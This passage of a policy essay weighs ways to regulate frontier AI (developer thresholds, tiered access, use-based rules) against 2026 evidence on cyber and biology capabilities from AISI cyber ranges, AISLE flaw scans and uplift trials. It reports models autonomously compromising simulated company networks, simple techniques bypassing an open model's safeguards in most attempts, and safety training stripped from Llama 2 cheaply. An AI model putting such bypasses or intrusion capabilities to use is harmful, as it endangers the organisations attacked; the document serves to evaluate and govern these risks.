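Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the developer. Their sample law covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where an internal failure can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

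Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with any model's abilities. A spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish an internal check. In another of their examples, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous, non-public biological data, and a much weaker model that has it. The two together could create a serious risk that neither creates alone. Separate capability profiles would not show this risk, but a duty on the company could cover both models.

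A spending threshold is also harder to evade than one based on dangerous test results, because a developer could avoid those results by not running the tests. With a spending threshold, nobody would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, and report major decisions between those reports.

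Officials would still need to check what companies told them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. It defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's 48 authors, so it is not independent support for their view.

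A developer might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law, especially since there are so few companies to watch. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the problem of dangerous models made by smaller companies. A company could also build a powerful system out of other companies' models while spending far less than $1 billion. Goemans and colleagues add that licences for companies may protect incumbents from competition, and that internal safety procedures can become a formality.

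In June 2026, a law of this kind would almost certainly have covered both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic would have had to tell the government about its plan to release Fable 5, and probably about the partners it had chosen for Mythos 5. This might have created a record of what officials knew and when they objected. But officials could have stopped the release only if the law gave them that power. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave this open, and say their approach could support anything from disclosure rules to the close supervision that nuclear power plants receive.

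### Different access for different users

Companies already give some users more help than others. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server so that the defender can check a repair, but it will not attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group for work such as authorised break-in tests, will also attack a live target.

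OpenAI says it trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A capability threshold would therefore treat all three levels much the same, although they offer an attacker very different help.

Anthropic has kept a similar arrangement since the June dispute. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use that model, because its abilities in cybersecurity and biology could be used for harm as well as good. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that restricted access gave defenders time to repair flaws before similar models reached the public or criminals. On this reasoning, a restricted tier is useful only until others develop similar models.

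These programmes make AI companies powerful in another industry. As Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes, they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, run the tiers instead:

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
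|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Broad and possibly anonymous, with open weights |
| 2 | Research and development | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises |
| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations only, with full records and no public weights |

An assessor would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

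tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

A system rated 2, 3, 1 and 2 would go into Tier 3, but one rated 2 on all four would stay in Tier 2, even if its moderate autonomy made its moderate capability much more dangerous. The rule therefore doesn't account for combinations of ratings, just as separate company thresholds don't account for combinations. MAIAM also places a whole system in one tier, which makes it coarser than Anthropic's plan to lift different safeguards for different groups.

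MAIAM would probably have been stricter than the government was in June. Fable 5 was a frontier model, and Toh and Jain do not let a harmless declared purpose lower the tier that a system's capability requires. The public would never have had access to Fable 5 unless the assessor accepted that its safeguards made it a less capable system than Mythos 5.

Under a regime whose only control was verifying users' identities and nationalities, Anthropic could have cut off just the people the order covered instead of everyone, although ordinary customers would have had to give up some privacy. The government soon adopted tiered access when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again.

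### Rules on use and defences outside the model

The argument for focusing on how models are used comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, first published in 2024), they argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing the setting in which it is used. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to know is general biology.

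Some supporters of this view would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, where attacks arrive. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, because an account's history shows intent better than a single request does. They make a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce in any setting.

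In May 2026, shortly before the dispute over Fable 5, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that restricting access to advanced models might help, but for a few months at most. They would rather governments spent money on security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and on better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses.

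They also listed three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and harder to justify: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order arguably had all three. Under their approach, officials would probably have left both models available, required Anthropic to watch for misuse of the bypass, and helped defenders repair software faster.

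This would have done little about the danger Lutnick named, at least at first. A foreign intelligence service will not obey American rules on use, and hospitals cannot repair all their software in a few weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem, that users can do little about a model that deceives or blackmails them. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about deliberate misuse, and say that their argument applies less strongly to other failures.

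Laws on use can also burden far more people than laws on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required companies that use AI in important decisions about consumers to write risk plans and impact assessments. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm helped determine who saw the advertisement. This objection does not apply to laws against hacking, or to a duty on the relatively few companies that host powerful models.

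### Why thresholds for models return

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. The case for keeping model thresholds is strongest when someone may publish or steal the weights, because the developer can't control other people's copies. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200.

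This objection is serious for tiered access but weaker for defences outside the model. An email scanner, for example, works just as well on an email written by a stolen model. Some control over users may also remain possible, because many people would run a large open model on rented computers. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check customers' identities or look for unusual patterns of computation. They acknowledge large legal, technical and commercial obstacles, and someone with enough hardware of their own would avoid the checks.

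Strict controls on hosted models may also push customers towards open weights. Lawfare notes that after the June order even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". Somebody therefore has to judge, before a model is released, whether its weights are too dangerous to publish. MAIAM includes such a judgement about models in its requirement that the weights of Tier 3 systems stay private.

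A law that covers companies needs similar judgements. A large developer may have dozens of models, and it cannot audit every minor update with the same care. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reporting duty applies to "major new capabilities" and to decisions likely to increase capability substantially, so someone must define "major" and "substantial". Their approach therefore still uses capability to decide what companies must report, though not which companies the law covers. They also see some merit in a mixed rule, under which a developer that had trained even one model above a compute threshold would have duties covering all its activities.

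The approaches can therefore serve different purposes. A company's spending could determine whether it must test its models and report the results. Those results could determine how well it must protect a model's weights and whether it may publish the weights. Access tiers for verified users could control who gets sensitive help from a hosted model, while defences outside the model would deal with attackers who don't use it.

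For this to work, the tests would have to include capability gains that come from outside the model. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. A threshold could be written in the same terms, for instance as what a small criminal group could do in two weeks with $10,000 of computing. In the earlier example, a model with a 10% success rate would cross the 50% threshold if the group could afford seven attempts. Developers would need to repeat the tests after release, as other people found better scaffolds. If another company built a system much more capable than the model inside it, that company would have to do some of the testing. Regulators may struggle to find such companies among the many that build on frontier models.

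Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the June order, suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control in an existing holding category of its export rules once officials have identified the technical features that concern them. All developers would then know which thresholds matter. With a published threshold and verified users, officials in June could have let approved defenders keep Mythos 5 and required Anthropic to limit only the public's access to Fable 5 until it had fixed the bypass. This would still have been disruptive, because the requests that got past the safeguards looked like ordinary programming, and Anthropic might have had to send much of its customers' legitimate programming work to a weaker model in the meantime.

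## Does one model do more than weaker models and tools combined?

People can combine separate models to cause harm, so the density view depends on how much more one highly capable model would help them.

Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, and it offers some support to both sides. In April 2026 the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In the same month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulated company network. The two findings are compatible, because AISLE tested one stage of the work and AISI tested the whole sequence.

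### Two flaws and eight models

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. His paper *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests on two of the flaws that Anthropic had published. The first was in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years and could give an outsider complete control of a machine.

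Fort cut out the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which data came from the network, and asked eight models to assess it for security problems. He did not ask them to search FreeBSD for the flaw. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

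The second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler, because finding it takes several steps of mathematical reasoning. For this flaw, the prompt also hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider. Of the eight models, only the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B explained the flaw fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the first flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

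After Fort published these results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable will also catch real flaws, so the perfect detection score means little for the models that failed on the repaired code. Fort acknowledged that the prompts had probably encouraged the models to look for problems.

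Fort concluded that in AI cybersecurity "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's advantage comes from what it builds around a model. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe this. But Fort listed the main limits himself. He called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they searched unaided, and said he was not claiming that Mythos Preview lacked ability.

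### Searching without hints

Critics focused on the first of those limits. Picking out the right twenty lines of code from several million is much of the work of finding a flaw, and in AISLE's test a person had done that. Fort responded in *System Over Model* with nano-analyzer, a scaffold that scans every file in a codebase. In separate requests, it has a model write a briefing on the file, look for flaws, review each finding sceptically several times, and decide whether to keep it. By default, a single small model, GPT-5.4-nano, handles every request.

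Fort first ran the scaffold on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, using six models with three runs each. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20B had been wrong about the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs. With the scaffold it was right all three times, though it now missed the real flaw once. Three runs are very few, but this is fairly good evidence that a scaffold can supply some of the judgement that a weak model lacks.

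He then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE's staff took the 30 to 40 that the scaffold ranked highest and examined them with coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

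This result answers much of the criticism about hints, since nobody told the scaffold where to look. It is weaker evidence that cheap models did the job alone, because people made the final selection. Fort also does not say which models powered the coding assistants, so a frontier model may have made the hardest judgements. Nor does he report that the scan found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. When he tried the scaffold on 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably found only a handful, while AISLE's more elaborate system had found all 15.

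Cheaper models did worse in an independent experiment. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, including both of AISLE's. The models received the files that contained each flaw but no hints about it, and each model tried every flaw three times using the same scaffold. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave it the right function, but it failed all three times when it had nearly 3,000 lines to read.

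The models' usual error was to settle early on other suspicious code in the same file. This suggests that isolating the code had made AISLE's first test considerably easier. However, the comparison between models is less reliable than it looks, because David and Gervais label the Claude model Opus 4.7 but list the identifier for Claude Opus 4, which was about a year old. They did not test Mythos Preview itself, so their results don't show how much better it would have done with the same scaffold and budget.

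### Mixing cheap models

AISLE also ran the closest thing to a test of combining weaker models and tools. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that the company's system had already found in eight open-source projects. Each model used the same simple scaffold and made four passes over the code. The models were told which files to examine but not what was wrong with them. A judging model gave credit only if an answer identified the same cause and effect as the original finding.

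The best single model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes, which cost $128. One pass each by four different models found 68 on average, because the models missed different flaws. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, so on this task a combination of weaker models did slightly better than a stronger one at about half the price.

The result has three limits that matter for capability density. GPT-5.6 luna is the smallest member of its family, and Simecek and colleagues deliberately used no frontier model as a detector, so the study does not show whether a mixture could match one. The flaws came from AISLE's own past discoveries, which exclude any flaws its system has never found. All the models also did the same job in parallel, so none depended on another's work. Mixing models this way lets some catch flaws that others miss, but it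 does not test the handovers on which the density argument depends.

The mixture also did worse on harder material. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in programs written in C, the language of most operating systems. Even with a written briefing on each file, all ten models together missed 11 of the 95 flaws, nine of them in C. Adding more weak models helps only if at least one of them can do the task.

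### From finding a flaw to using it

A second criticism of AISLE's tests is that they measured whether models could recognise a flaw, but not whether they could turn it into a working attack. Fort did ask models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they reasoned about it well, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get around one important obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, which nobody ran. Fort thought the real difference between Mythos Preview and cheaper models might be this kind of invention, though he expected the gap to shrink if the cheaper models could use tools.

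Later tests by the British and American governments found a large difference at this stage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The tester gives the model each flaw, so it does not have to find one. The strongest models gained full control over what the program runs, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, then the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so on none.

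If every available weak model scores zero at a necessary stage, dividing the work among them won't complete the project. But this argument concerns the level of a single ability. A specialised tool that wrote exploits as well as Mythos Preview would fill the gap just as well as a broad model. So the ExploitBench results give more direct support for controlling models with a particular dangerous ability than for controlling models with many.

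### Attacks from start to finish

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, test the stages of an attack together. AISI built them because, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains, even expert-level security puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack may link dozens of steps across many machines. The first range, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their estimate of harm. The attack spans about 20 machines and ends with full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps fall into nine milestones and that each model works through a standard scaffold with ordinary security tools.

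In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5, which finished in one more run than Anterola and colleagues reported. Every run had a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Result published | Runs finished | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
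| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The first version had failed on that range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment the range was meant to test.

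These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders, the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. AISI therefore built harder ranges. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results from the hardest so far, called Zero Energy. This range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberate way through. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in stages in June, failed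 every time.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Zorz also lists many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but nobody watching it, one standard security feature was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most companies. Even so, AISI gave the models only a goal, and they did their own research to reach it, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

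### What the ranges show about combination

A model that finishes a cyber range has every ability the attack requires and can keep the whole attack in order. AISLE's tests cannot show that a model can do all of this. But AISI tested one model at a time and compared each only with other single models. Its results show that stronger models do better than weaker ones working alone, but not whether the weaker ones could have done as well together.

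The large differences between models may also come from small differences at each step. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent. A model that finished one run in ten would succeed at each step 93% of the time, and a model that finished six in ten would succeed 98% of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, reports a similar pattern on separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on tasks in attacking networks, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time. On tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, the figures were 100% and 85%. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, where one model never failed and the other never succeeded. Small differences compounding over many steps could partly explain this larger gap, although Zero Energy is probably also harder at each step than Irregular's tasks.

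Multiplication cannot explain every result, however. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 separate security tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while Opus 4.6 had reached step 16. Two models with nearly equal separate skills progressed different distances when they had to link those skills. This is the best evidence from these tests that a capability profile can miss something about a model's ability to carry out a whole project.

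GLM-5.2 may have reached one step that it could not do, and a second model with that skill might have carried the attack forward. Or it may have failed to follow a long plan, and a scaffold that kept better notes might have helped. AISI says it cannot tell from the record of steps whether the model lacked security skill or long-range planning, and it treats results from so few ranges as weaker evidence than its larger set of separate tasks. Supporters of the density view need a third explanation, that the difficulty lies in passing work between the parts of a combined system and that no reasonable scaffold would remove it. The AISI results are consistent with this explanation but do not support it over the other two.

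The strong models also relied on handovers during long runs. A run on The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* explains that the scaffold compresses the earlier part of a long run so that the model can continue. In effect, the model hands its work to itself many times through summaries. Drexler's argument predicts this kind of internal handover, and the best models finish despite it. Users of separate models could pass on similar summaries, but a summary one model writes for another may be less useful than one it writes for itself.

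### Trials in biology

In biology, testers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, an experiment that cybersecurity mostly lacks. These trials measure how much AI helps beginners, and two from early 2026 reached very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices attempted a series of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (nearly 7%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Because so few people in either group completed the sequence, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

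*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested work that people can do at a computer. It found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' abilities.

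The contrast fits Anterola and colleagues' view that models help least with the practical stages. For the density view, this means that gathering more knowledge in one model may do little for a project that stalls in the laboratory. But both trials used models from 2025, which are now well behind the frontier, so a null result for those models is weak evidence about today's. Both trials measured what AI adds to internet access, and neither compared one broad model with several narrower ones, so a participant who gained from one model might have gained as much from several.

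### The missing comparison

None of these tests compares one strong model with a well-built system of weaker ones on the same full task at equal cost. Sakana's Fugu comes close to this comparison in form, but its component models were themselves near the frontier, and its published results did not cover dangerous abilities.

The Last Ones would be a suitable task, because strong models finish it often but not always and weaker ones seldom do. A government tester could run three arrangements on it in a closed network, with the same tools and time. The first would be the strong model alone. The second would be the assembly of weaker models and tools, built by people who want it to succeed, since a badly built one would prove nothing. The third would be the strong model again, but with a fresh copy for each stage that received only a written handover from the last. The gap between the first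 and third arrangements would show how much handovers reduce performance when the same model does every stage. The density argument depends on the size of that effect, which a comparison between strong and weak models alone would not isolate.

Comparing models at equal cost matters because their prices differ greatly. By AISI's figures, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that got less far. A tester could therefore run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts alone might close some gaps between models. If Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts reflects its true success rate and its attempts are independent, nine attempts would give it a 61% chance of finishing at least once, about the same as one attempt by the newer Mythos Preview. A real defender might notice the first failed attempt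 and block the rest, so the test should also penalise attempts that trigger alarms, which The Last Ones does not do.

Model fees are only part of the cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that we should compare the cost of the whole process at a fixed standard of quality. If a cheap model produces many doubtful findings, paying people to check them may use up the savings on fees. The fees for AISLE's FreeBSD scan were under $100, but the total cost would also include the time staff spent on the 30 to 40 best candidates.

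The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. In the earlier handover calculation, poor handovers reduced the chance of success from 59% to 24%. Testers could usually detect a difference that large with about 30 runs of each arrangement, which would cost roughly $5,000 per arrangement at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A good scaffold reduced the chance only to 54%, and detecting that would take about 1,500 runs and $250,000 per arrangement. A small trial could therefore show whether combining abilities in one model makes a large difference to a long attack. If it found no large difference, a government would have little reason to set a separate threshold for density in cybersecurity, even if a more expensive trial later found a difference of a few percentage points.

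## How soon does the same capability become available elsewhere?

Restricting one model keeps its capabilities from people only until they can get them elsewhere. A rival company usually matches the model first, with its own safeguards. Some months later an open-weight model matches it, and anyone with enough computing power can then use the capability unsupervised. Later, a model small enough to run on a laptop can do the same work. These events can be a year apart, so an estimate of "the lag" is of little use unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

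### Rival companies

Rivals can catch up within weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview scores 165 and GPT-5.5 scores 162 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics saw the similar results, and the absence of any catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch, as reasons to worry less about Mythos.

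GPT-5.5 was weaker on long attacks. It finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack less often, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 did not complete the second simulated network, Cooling Tower. But by late July, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

If a rival model matches a capability but its safeguards hold, criminals still can't use the capability. The first match therefore matters most to a government that wants to reserve the capability for its own agencies or approved defenders, while the first match by an open-weight model matters more for keeping it from criminals.

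### Three estimates for open-weight models

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, then compared release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on individual tasks, but on simulated network attacks it matched only one from the previous November. AISI had measured a longer gap, of six to ten months, for open models released between January and September 2025. It thought its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because its staff had made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

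Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4, a March model that scored 157, and GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The shortest of the three estimates is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

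### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI also counted to the date of its analysis. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the weights came out between four and six months after the closed models on either side of it, which is close to AISI's July estimate.

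The choice of tests also matters, as the results for GLM-5.2 show. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares GLM-5.2 with closed models on a general index from Artificial Analysis, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares them on tests the American government selected.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| General index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
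| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The same model was thus three to seven months behind, depending on the test. Open models are not always further behind in cybersecurity than in general, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity.

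Whether the questions are public seems to matter more. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on public ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, or tune a model to the kind of task in a well-known benchmark. Closed developers can do this too, so it explains the difference only if open developers do it more or gain more from it.

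Epoch AI's other estimates also vary. On its general index, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months by May 2026. The four-month lag equaled eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

For cyber abilities, four to seven months is therefore a better planning figure than three. There is much less evidence for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks.

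### Equal scores and unequal abilities

Two models can have the same average score but differ on the hardest tasks. If one model solves 50 easy problems out of 100 and another solves 40 easy ones and 10 hard ones, both score 50%, but only the second can do the hard tasks that concern regulators.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, came close to this pattern. Raschka puts it 95 days behind the frontier on the general index. But on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on a browser, it never gained full control, while the best closed models often did. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model kept long attacks on track much better than GLM-5.2 had, but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

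The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so a rival that trained a model on Claude's answers would collect plenty of good programming but few working exploits. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of the abilities they cover. The test results fit this explanation but don't show that Moonshot distilled Claude. A developer can also build the missing skill in other ways. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in controlled environments, and Axios reports that it beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with a score of 84.5%.

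The gap on hard tasks soon narrowed. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. With simple techniques, they could bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which benefits when a free competitor looks dangerous, but CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

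AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is stronger evidence, because AISI sells no models. In December it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the model in the June dispute, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the Kimi weights came out on 4 November, just under five months later. On this evidence, an open model took more than twice as long to catch up on hard cyber tasks as on Raschka's general index, where the lag was 64 days.

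If officials restrict a model on grounds of capability density, because it combines particular abilities, a single open model matches that combination only once it has caught up on the ability that takes it longest. For GLM-5.2, that would mean a lag of nearly seven months, even though it was only about four months behind on separate cyber tasks. But a user who can combine several open models needs each ability in at least one of them, so the combination might become available earlier.

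### Smaller models and cheap hardware

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it possible for everyone to run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte. Even then, the weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 12 MacBook Pro laptops with the maximum memory.

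Such a model reaches cheap hardware only when a much smaller one can do the same work. This is what capability per parameter, the technical sense of "capability density", measures. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* explains the method. The researchers first measured how performance rises with size in a set of reference models. They then took each other model and worked out how large a reference model would have to be to perform equally well:

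capability per parameter = size of the equally good reference model ÷ size of the model itself

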